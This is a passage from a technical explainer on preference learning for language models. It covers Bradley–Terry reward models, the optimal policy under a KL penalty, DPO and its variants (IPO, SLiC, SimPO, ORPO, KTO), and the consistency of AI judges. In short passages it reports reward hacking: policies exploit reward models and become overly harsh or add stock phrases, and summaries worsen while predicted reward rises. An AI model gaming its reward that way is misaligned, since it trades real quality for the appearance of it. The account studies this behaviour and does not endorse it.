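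Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used the strength of preferences, by subtracting a margin m that is larger when the judge marked the preferred response as much better:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response) − m)

With the margin, the comparison data includes grades, and the gap between two scores no longer equals the log-odds of preference. Suppose 75% of judges prefer A to B and every judgment carries a margin of 1. The plain loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by log 3, or 1.10. With the margin, the best gap is 1.78, which the logistic function would convert to 86% instead of 75%. The scores still put the responses in order, but the gap doesn't directly give the choice probability.

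All of these language-model projects retained the scalar reward and pooling. They mostly changed how judges gave their answers and which answers the researchers kept. Newcomers still learn the plain pairwise version. For example, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, presents it as the way to build a reward model.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers then adjust the policy to maximise the average score minus the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy and discourages it from producing the same response every time. In the story task of Ziegler and colleagues, judges assessed only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

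This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write p(y) for the policy's probability of producing response y, q(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the score. The policy should maximise:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The solution takes three steps:

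1. Combine the two sums. The objective becomes −β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / (q(y) e^(r(y)/β))].
2. The terms q(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so divide them by their total, Z. This gives a proper probability distribution, p*(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective is now β log Z − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p*(y)).
3. The policy has no influence on Z. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of p from p*, which is smallest when p equals p*.

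The best policy is therefore proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/beta). Comparisons can't determine whether a constant has been added to every score for a prompt, but adding one multiplies each term and Z by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. DPO starts from this formula for the best policy.

Actual training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could measure the shortfall in an experiment where a program supplied a known reward. After two million training samples, the number they used in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still significantly below the best possible reward. Longer training closed most of the gap.

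### How score differences become odds

Suppose 75% of judges prefer response A to response B. The odds are 3 to 1, so a reward model that fits these choices exactly gives A a score log 3 higher than B's. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce either response, then according to the formula, the best policy favours A by e^(log 3 / β) = 3^(1/β) to 1.

Three quarters of the judges preferred A and a quarter preferred B. With a beta of 1, the policy favours A by 3 to 1, matching the judges' proportions. With a beta of 0.1, it favours A by 3^10, or 59,049, to 1, so it would almost never produce B.

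Published values of beta are often even smaller. The table applies the same calculation to three of the projects above, all of which used scores on the log-odds scale. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 for summaries, but the calculation does not apply to their values because they rescaled their scores to have a variance of 1.

| Project | Beta | Best policy's odds for A over B |
|---|---|---|
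| Stiennon and colleagues | 0.05 | about 3.5 billion to 1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | about 7 × 10^23 to 1 |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | about 10^477 to 1 |

The objective favours these odds, but no developer trains a policy until it reaches them. The objective for the main InstructGPT models also included a term that rewarded predicting ordinary text, which would change the optimum. Bai and colleagues considered their KL penalty so small that it might be unnecessary. The KL divergence in their runs was typically below 100, which makes the penalty less than 0.1, about the score gap for a 52.5% preference. The length of their training probably limited the policy more than beta did.

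A small beta also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. With a beta of 0.05, overestimating the reward gap between two responses by 0.2 multiplies the policy's odds of producing the overrated one by e^4, or about 55. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and asked judges to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved and then deteriorated, although the reward model predicted further improvement. At the weakest penalty, its scores were negatively correlated with the judges' preferences.

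The size of a score difference also affects the policy when the scores are accurate. Suppose the reference policy is 1,000 times more likely to produce B than A, and beta is 0.1. If 60% of judges prefer A, the best policy is still about 17 times more likely to produce B. If 75% prefer A, it is about 59 times more likely to produce A. Most judges prefer A in both cases, but the policy's more likely response changes from B to A.

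The size of the scores matters again when one network answers many prompts and improving its responses to some makes others worse. Suppose that, measured relative to the reference policy, policy X scores 1 on each of ten prompts, while policy Y scores 3 on eight prompts and −5 on the other two. Y has the higher total, 14 against 10, so training on the scores favours Y. If the developers doubled every negative score, each prompt's responses would stay in the same order, but Y's total would fall to 4 and training would favour X.

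The Bradley–Terry model does not determine which of these rewards to use. It predicts choices between two responses to the same prompt, and accurate predictions do not establish that a policy should maximise the average score. Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, apart from simplicity and earlier practice, and suggested that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might be better. The opposing argument, that only the order of the scores matters, depends on what developers want the reward to measure, which a later section discusses.

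## Which parts of the model do DPO and later losses keep?

DPO keeps all four parts of the model, because it still uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit one score per response to the same pooled comparisons as RLHF. Several later losses replace the logistic link, and one needs no comparisons, but all of them still compute one score per response and use it for all judges.

### Deriving DPO from the best policy

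In RLHF, developers start with a reward and look for the policy that is best for it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the problem round and asked for which reward a given policy would be best. They started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, p*(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where q is the reference policy and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation then takes four steps:

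1. Take the logarithm of both sides: log p*(y) = log q(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.
2. Solve for the reward: r(y) = β log(p*(y) / q(y)) + β log Z.
3. Subtract the reward of B from the reward of A. Z depends only on the prompt, so it disappears: r(A) − r(B) = β log(p*(A) / q(A)) − β log(p*(B) / q(B)).
4. Put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, which now gives the probability of preferring A to B without mentioning the reward.

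Write s(y) for β log(p(y) / q(y)), where p is the policy under training. Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

loss = −log σ(s(preferred response) − s(other response))

This is the standard reward-model loss with s in place of r. The fitted policy therefore has the same odds as RLHF's best policy. In the earlier example, where 75% of judges prefer A, those odds are 3^(1/β) to 1.

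The third step makes the method practical by cancelling Z, a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues point out that Z takes a lot of computation to estimate, even when the reward is known. It cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only score differences. The cancellation doesn't depend on the logistic curve, so it would also work with Thurstone's normal curve. It would not work with a model of judges who rate one response at a time, because each rating depends on the level of a single score and there is no second score to subtract.

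When rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt, DPO in effect uses the one for which the partition function Z equals 1. Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that every set of equivalent rewards contains such a reward. Writing the reward in terms of the policy therefore doesn't rule out any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express.

Each comparison raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. The size of the update is proportional to a weight, σ(s(other) − s(preferred)), where s is the policy's score for a response. The weight is 0.12 if the policy already scores the preferred response 2 higher, and 0.88 if it scores it 2 lower. Without this weighting, training could make the language model's output degenerate. However, the loss constrains only the ratio between the two probabilities. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference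 Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that both responses can become less likely while their ratio moves in the preferred direction.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, the models continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. Both methods have the same objective, so this result reflects how well each optimises it. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time.

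Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even if judges' choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the Bradley–Terry fit has a finite optimum. If judges' choices form a cycle, for instance, both methods lead to the same compromise. DPO therefore keeps the errors that come from assuming a scalar reward, even though it removes the reward model.

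### What goes wrong when preferences are certain

The condition about a finite optimum fails when one response always wins. To analyse this case, Azar and colleagues wrote down a more general objective. The policy produces a response y, and a fixed distribution μ produces an opponent y′. In practice, μ is the policy that generated the responses in the dataset. The policy should maximise:

average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

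Here Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of the preference probability. RLHF and DPO are the special case in which Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds. The log-odds of preferring y to y′ are then r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, so the objective is the same as RLHF's up to that constant.

Log-odds have no upper limit, and they rise steeply near certainty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%. If judges always prefer A to B, the reward gap is infinite, so the best policy never produces B, and no finite value of the penalty weight beta can keep it near the reference policy.

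A small sample of judges is often unanimous, even though judges as a whole seldom are. If 80% of judges prefer A, three independent judgments will all favour A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With one judgment per pair, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1. RLHF fits its reward model to the same data and should in theory have the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids it in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and the policy closer to the reference policy. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a reward model.

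### IPO replaces log-odds with win probabilities

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which sets Ψ(P) equal to P. The reward for a response is then the average probability that it is preferred to a response drawn from μ. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty remains effective.

Suppose A always beats B, and both μ and the reference policy produce each response half the time. Half of A's opponents are then copies of A, against which it wins with probability 0.5, and the other half are B, against which it wins with probability 1. A's average win probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and B's is 0.25. The best policy's odds for A are e^((0.75 − 0.25)/β). With β = 1, the odds are 1.65 to 1, so the policy produces A with probability 0.62. The table gives A's probability for this case and for one in which 75% of judges prefer A.

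| Beta | DPO, 75% prefer A | IPO, 75% prefer A | DPO, all prefer A | IPO, all prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.99 |

The same beta penalizes more strongly in IPO than in DPO, because IPO's rewards span a smaller range. A small beta still makes IPO's policy almost deterministic. When all judges agree, beta controls IPO's policy but has no influence on DPO's.

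A preference dataset does not contain average win probabilities, only the results of single comparisons. Azar and colleagues proved that IPO can use those results directly, with a squared error in place of the logistic loss. In DPO's notation, and apart from a constant factor, the loss for one comparison is:

loss = (s(preferred response) − s(other response) − 1/2)²

If A always wins, the score gap settles at 1/2. If 75% of judges prefer A, three quarters of the comparisons pull the gap towards 1/2 and one quarter towards −1/2, so it settles at the average, 1/4. With more than two responses, the proof requires both responses in each pair to be drawn independently from μ. UltraFeedback doesn't meet this condition, because every pair includes the highest-rated response.

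Azar and colleagues present IPO as a method that does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model. IPO does drop the logistic link, because it makes no assumption about how scores produce choices. It also does not assume that one number per response explains the choices, since average win probabilities exist even when preferences form a cycle. But IPO still maximises one number per response, the average win probability, and Azar and colleagues mention that developers could run ordinary RLHF with that number as the reward. IPO therefore keeps the scalar reward as a training target, but not as an explanation of how judges choose. It also keeps comparison data and pooling, since the win probabilities are averages over judges.

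The evidence for IPO in the same paper comes from toy problems without a language model. In the largest, judges were indifferent between 1,000 responses, so the best policy was to produce all of them equally often. The dataset had 1,000 random comparisons, about two per response, so by chance some responses had only wins and others only losses. Even with a large beta, DPO concentrated on a few of the winners and gave some of the losers almost zero probability. IPO stayed close to the uniform policy when beta was large, but not when it was small.

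Another of their examples is less convincing. Of its four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but wins only 25% of its comparisons with the third and fourth. With a beta of 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first, and Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% figure. But if judges compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by total wins, and the fourth response wins most. Because the reference policy in this example is uniform, DPO's exact optimum would then also favour the fourth response. DPO's loss alone therefore does not explain the reported difference, which probably comes from sampling or incomplete training.

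### SLiC, SimPO and ORPO

Researchers have proposed many more losses, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists eight variants under offline DPO alone. Three well-known methods, SLiC, SimPO and ORPO, keep comparison data, a scalar score and pooling. They differ in how they define the score or use the gap between two scores.

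Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, describe its score as the log-probability of the response, and Raheja and Pochhi write the loss with a margin of 1:

loss = max(0, 1 − [s(preferred) − s(other)]) + a term that keeps the policy near the supervised model

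SLiC's hinge loss replaces the logistic link and discards more information than IPO does. The next table shows the score gap that minimises each loss for a single pair of responses, ignoring SLiC's second term.

| Share of judges who prefer A | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 100% | no finite gap | 0.50 | 1 or more |

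The gap DPO fits between two responses is the log-odds of the preference, and IPO's is the majority's lead over 50%. SLiC's gap is the same for a narrow majority as for a near-unanimous one, so it shows only which response the majority preferred.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) keeps the logistic function but changes the score. It divides the log-probability of a response by the response's length and drops the reference policy:

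loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(other) − γ), where s(y) = (β / length of y) × log p(y)

SimPO divides a response's total log-probability by its length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. This is meant to reduce the bias towards long responses. If the average log-probability per token is −1, a 100-token response has a total of −100 and a 200-token response has a total of −200, but SimPO gives them equal scores. The constant γ in SimPO works like the margin in Llama 2's reward model.

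SimPO uses DPO's formula but not its derivation, since its score does not come from inverting the best policy under a KL penalty. Dumoulin and colleagues offer another way to interpret scores without a reference policy. If s(y) is log p(y), the Bradley–Terry formula becomes p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A policy that fits the choices exactly then produces A three times as often as B when 75% of judges prefer A. They call the learned distribution the annotator's implicit preference distribution. In a simulation with about 33,000 comparisons that followed the Bradley–Terry model, a small network closely recovered this distribution. The interpretation does not apply to SimPO, because SimPO divides log p(y) by length, and the resulting scores are not the logarithms of the policy's probabilities.

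Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines supervised training and preference training in one stage:

loss = −log p(preferred) + λ × (a term that contrasts the odds of the two responses)

ORPO has no reference policy. The first term of its loss directly pushes up the preferred response's probability, which DPO's loss does not guarantee. ORPO compares responses by their odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the policy's probability of producing the response. Raheja and Pochhi therefore list its preference model as "odds ratio" instead of Bradley–Terry, but ORPO still compares one number for each response.

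### KTO and rankings change the data

KTO matters for the idea of a shared commitment because it learns from labels on single responses and does not need pairs. In outline, the loss is:

loss = average of w(y) × ℓ₊(y) over good responses + average of w(y) × ℓ₋(y) over bad responses

The functions ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are asymmetric, in line with prospect theory, and w sets the weight of each example. DPO subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, which cancels β log Z. When only one response is labeled, this term does not cancel, so the loss has to fix the zero point of the scores in some other way. Prospect theory suggests using a reference point, from which it measures gains and losses.

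KTO gives up comparison data and replaces the logistic link with functions that do not describe a choice between two responses. It keeps the scalar reward and pooling. Its labels on individual responses can contain information that a comparison lacks, since a judge can mark two poor responses as bad. If a developer derives the labels from existing comparisons, however, the better of two poor responses becomes a "good" example.

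The Plackett–Luce version of DPO departs from pairs in the other direction, by using rankings of several responses. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. If three responses have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 6/10 × 3/4, or 0.45. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is:

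loss = −Σ_i log(e^(s(i)) / Σ_(j≥i) e^(s(j)))

Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO extends to the Plackett–Luce model. The unknown term multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction equally, so it cancels again. With two responses, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. The scalar reward and pooling remain. Luce's choice axiom extends the logistic link to larger sets, so near-duplicate responses are a problem here too.

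### Can more than one policy minimise the DPO loss?

*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* argues that minimising DPO's loss may not yield the best policy, although the equivalence between DPO and RLHF suggests that it does. According to the paper, the Bradley–Terry model does not always have a unique maximum likelihood fit, so the DPO loss can have several minimisers, only one of which corresponds to the true reward.

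Azar and colleagues give a small example of this kind in their appendix. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, but judges only ever compare A with B. If 75% prefer A, beta is 1 and the reference policy is uniform, any policy that makes A three times as likely as B minimises DPO's loss, whether it produces C a third of the time or 96% of the time. RLHF's best policy depends on C's true reward, which can't be inferred from the dataset.

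Azar and colleagues used their version of this example to show that IPO's loss can also have infinitely many minimisers. Missing comparisons therefore cause the problem, and replacing the logistic link does not fix it. They proved that IPO has a unique solution if μ can produce every response that the reference policy can. Real datasets contain only a few of the possible responses to each prompt, so the probabilities the policy gives to the others depend on how the network generalises.

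The proposed alternative is an energy-based model, which gives each item a number, its energy, and derives a probability distribution from these numbers. According to the paper, this model always has a unique maximum likelihood fit. The corresponding training method, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), can use the same pairs as DPO or more than two responses per prompt, and it consistently beat DPO on open benchmarks in the paper's own experiments. These results support EPA as a training method, but they are weaker evidence that the unique fit explains its advantage, because a finite set of pairs still contains no judgments of the responses it leaves out.

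### When DPO and two-stage RLHF part ways

The proof that DPO and RLHF agree assumes unlimited data and networks that can represent any reward or policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without these assumptions. They assumed that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and measured each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. The table gives their results for unlimited data.

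| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy. |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy within reach, and DPO can do worse. |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy, and RLHF can do worse. |
| No | No | Either can win, unless both networks can express the same rewards, in which case they tie. |

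When only the policy network is too limited, RLHF can still learn the true reward and then look for the policy that earns the most reward. DPO looks for the policy whose probability ratios best predict the judges' choices, and that policy may not earn the most reward. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons between the current policy's responses during training, does not close this gap. However, it can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO when the two networks can express the same rewards but neither can express the true one.

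A limited reward model is realistic, since the largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion. However, Shi and colleagues argue that an inadequate policy network is more common. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the first token must reflect the value of everything that could follow it. This makes the best policy more complicated than the reward it comes from.

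They also showed that the complexity matters when data is limited. In their two-token example, the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. From n comparisons, a fast method can estimate the reward with an error of order √(k log d / n), whereas DPO's error is at least of order d/n. If k is 10 and d is 10,000, these rates are about 0.1 and 1 for 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. They become equal at about 1.1 million comparisons, beyond which these bounds no longer show an advantage for RLHF. A slower method has an error of order k log d / n, which is smaller than DPO's at any sample size. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank, though larger models could behave differently.

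Raheja and Pochhi describe a result by Song and colleagues that DPO and IPO need a dataset covering the responses of every policy they might consider, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's responses because it generates new ones as it trains. Raheja and Pochhi use this to explain why PPO does better than DPO when preference data lacks variety.

None of these differences arises from judges violating the Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues studied such violations using a quantity they call triangle-curl. They calculate it by drawing three responses at random, adding up the log-odds of preference around the loop, squaring the sum and averaging over many draws. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

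With a large enough network, the gap between DPO's average loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve can provably be reduced to at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. Suppose there are three equally likely responses, and judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with 0.8, and A to C with 0.8 instead of the 0.903 that the Bradley–Terry model implies. The log-odds around the loop add up to 0.85 and the triangle-curl is 0.16, so the gap is at most 0.007. If judges instead form a cycle and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.7 each, the limit rises to 0.06, nine times as high. Predicting 50% for every pair gives an average loss of 0.69.

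Wills and colleagues proved that if the choice probabilities and the scores also stay within fixed bounds, part of this shortfall in how well DPO predicts choices remains however large the network is. Their analysis excludes completely certain preferences, the case IPO was designed for. They do not treat how well DPO predicts choices as a full measure of the quality of a policy's responses. They leave a method for estimating triangle-curl from real comparisons to future work.

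## What changes when AI judges, rubrics or automatic checks give the feedback?

Using AI judges changes the source of the labels but not the Bradley–Terry loss. It also makes the Bradley–Terry model easier to test, because researchers can have an AI judge compare every pair in a set of responses as often as they like. Strong AI judges violate transitivity in a small share of cases, and weak ones do so almost as often as random choices would. Rubrics and automatic checks remove the need to fit a Bradley–Terry model, but they still give each response a single number.

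### How an AI judge's answers become labels

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced RLAIF. It used AI labels for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers made each AI label in four steps:

1. A language model wrote two responses to a prompt, typically one meant to provoke harmful output.
2. A separate feedback model received the conversation, a written principle and the two responses as options (A) and (B). One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"
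3. The researchers took the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the answers (A) and (B), and rescaled them to add up to 1.
4. They used the rescaled probabilities as targets for the reward model.

Suppose the feedback model gives (A) a probability of 0.48 and (B) 0.12. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives targets of 0.8 and 0.2, which replace the vote shares in the loss that Christiano and colleagues used for split votes. The loss is smallest when the score gap equals log(t / (1 − t)), where t is the target for response A. In this example, the gap is log 4, or about 1.39. One AI label can therefore express a degree of preference, whereas one human choice records only a win or a loss. These soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. The researchers suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. However, they checked calibration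 on evaluation questions, and a model's confidence in an answer is not the same as the share of people who would choose it.

The feedback model also introduces a form of pooling. The researchers wrote 16 principles and picked one at random for each comparison, which they judged made the reward model more robust. The reward model then has to fit an average over principles, and that average may not fit the Bradley–Terry model even if each principle does. Suppose one principle gives a probability of 0.9 for preferring A to B and 0.9 for preferring B to C, while another makes every pair a toss-up. Each fits Bradley–Terry on its own, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 for preferring A to C. If both principles are picked equally often, the averages are 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.74 for A over C, but Bradley–Terry would require 0.84 for the last pair.

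In a variant of the method, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning usually named the better response, so the answer's probability was close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped these target probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to its nearest end. Without clamping, the policies learned to produce more extreme responses. Clamping to 20–80% improved results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so the researchers used 40–60% for their main results.

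A target of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, so clamping caps the target score gap at log 1.5, or about 0.41. An unclamped target of 0.99 would require a gap of 4.60. Nearly all the original values were close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the clamped ones must have been 0.4 or 0.6, labels that show which response won but not by how much.

Clamped labels can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when the judge is consistent. Suppose the feedback model is nearly certain that A is better than B, B better than C, and A better than C, and clamping sets all three targets to 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two targets imply a probability of 0.69 that A is preferred to C. The best fit has score gaps of about 0.27 between neighbouring responses and 0.54 between A and C. Clamping therefore caps the score gap implied by each target at 0.41, but a fitted gap can exceed that.

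Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies more harmless than policies trained with RLHF. However, AI labels did not prevent the policies from exploiting the reward model. With too much training, the policies became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

### AI labels against human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels directly with human ones, which Constitutional AI had not done. The judge was a version of Google's PaLM 2. It wrote an explanation of which of two responses was better, and the researchers then took its probabilities for the answers "1" and "2". They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because AI judges often favour a response for its position in the prompt.

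Lee and colleagues found that human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those from a supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Evaluators rated 88% of responses from the policy trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Labels can produce good policies without satisfying the Bradley–Terry model, so these results don't show whether AI labels satisfy it.

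Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders removes position bias between equally good responses, but it distorts the labels of unequal ones. Suppose a judge's log-odds equal the true score gap, plus 2 in favour of whichever response comes first. If A's true lead over B is log 3, a 75% preference, the judge chooses A with probability 0.96 when A comes first and 0.29 when it comes second, which averages to 0.62 instead of 0.75. If B leads C by the same amount, the averaged labels for these two pairs imply, under Bradley–Terry, that A beats C with probability 0.73, but the averaged label for A against C is 0.77. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the true gaps.

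### Do AI judges satisfy the model?

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two LLM judges on instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. They took responses from three language models at a time, had the judge compare every pair in both orders, and averaged the results. The table shows how often the three preferences violated transitivity.

| Quality of the three models, from first to third | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
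|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps throughout | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Random choices would give 25%, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were close to random. To test the loop condition directly, Xu and colleagues also used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict each preference from the other two. By their measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were about twice as far from the predictions as GPT-4-Turbo's.

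Position bias explains part of the intransitivity. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, changing the order of the responses reversed at least one of the three verdicts for more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo also violated transitivity more often when order affected a verdict, but some violations remained when order had no effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's implicit criteria can produce a rock-paper-scissors pattern among similar responses. Asking the judge for written reasoning reduced position bias but made transitivity violations more common. Allowing ties made both problems worse.

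When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles between language models, but the averages still didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo's own responses tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's responses would also beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time; the actual figure was 72%. The average matters for a leaderboard, but a reward model has to score responses to individual prompts, where the cycles occur.

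Other studies report rates that look very different. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The overall rate of transitivity violations was 0.8% to 4.1%, with most violations in a few documents. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to any group connected by cycles, and one inconsistent choice can connect many responses. Suppose a judge ranks ten responses consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. Only 8 of the 120 possible groups of three (6.7%) form a cycle, but all ten responses belong to a connected group, so the *ELSPR* measure would be 100%.

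Yu and colleagues then removed about a fifth of their training data to eliminate preference cycles and fine-tuned a judge on the rest. This judge was more consistent, with non-transitivity of 50.50% compared with 64.28% for a judge trained on all the data, but its agreement with human evaluators was only 0.6 percentage points higher.

More capable models may make more consistent choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose one question from each pair and answer it. Models that scored higher on a general capability index were less likely to make cyclic choices among three questions (choosing A over B, B over C and C over A), with a correlation of −0.67. When the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant.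 With the same exclusion, the correlation for choices between professional tasks was only −0.25. The models were choosing what to do, not judging responses, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI judges.

### Are the cycles random errors?

Researchers who train on AI labels often treat preference cycles as noise. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), for example, assumes that cycles arise mainly from random errors, and filters the labels by searching for the largest set of preferences without a cycle. This should bring the labels closer to the judge's real ordering if the errors are random, but if the cycles are systematic, it removes some of the judge's consistent preferences.

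*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single ordering plus noise could explain language models' choices. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the prompt and with the two items in both orders.

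The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, which any preference model with one score per item must satisfy. Nearly all combinations of language model and task violated it by more than sampling error could explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Giving each person a single score cannot reproduce these choices, whatever curve converts score differences into probabilities.

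Several consistent orderings can produce a cycle when combined. Suppose a language model ranks three items A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. It then prefers A to B two thirds of the time, B to C two thirds of the time, and C to A two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of this kind, with a separate set of scores for each ordering k:

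P(A ≻ B) = Σ_k w_k [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))]

Here w_k is how often the language model uses ordering k, and α_k is the probability that it then chooses at random. With one ordering and α = 0.1, this is the formula Christiano and colleagues used to allow for careless human judges.

The researchers tested the mixture by holding out all comparisons of some pairs and predicting them from the rest. The mixture generally predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

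More than one ordering doesn't necessarily mean more than one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one, which is better described as confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns and that nobody has independently validated the orderings. None of their items were responses to a prompt, so the same test on an AI judge's labels could give a different result. If the result carries over, replacing a crowd of human judges with one AI judge would not remove the pooling problem, because a single set of scores would still average over several orderings.

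### Feedback that does not need a Bradley–Terry fit

Some comparison datasets built with AI judges cannot contain cycles, because comparisons made from one number per response are always transitive. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that researchers turned UltraFeedback into comparisons by averaging GPT-4's ratings of each response for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. An average of 8 against 7.75 gives the same label as 9 against 3, so the labels contain no choice probabilities for the logistic link to fit. A developer could instead use the ratings directly as rewards.

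The table lists five kinds of feedback that replace the Bradley–Terry fit, and the parts of the model each one keeps.

| Feedback | Comparison data | Scalar reward | Logistic link | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's direct score | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | One judge's scores serve everyone |
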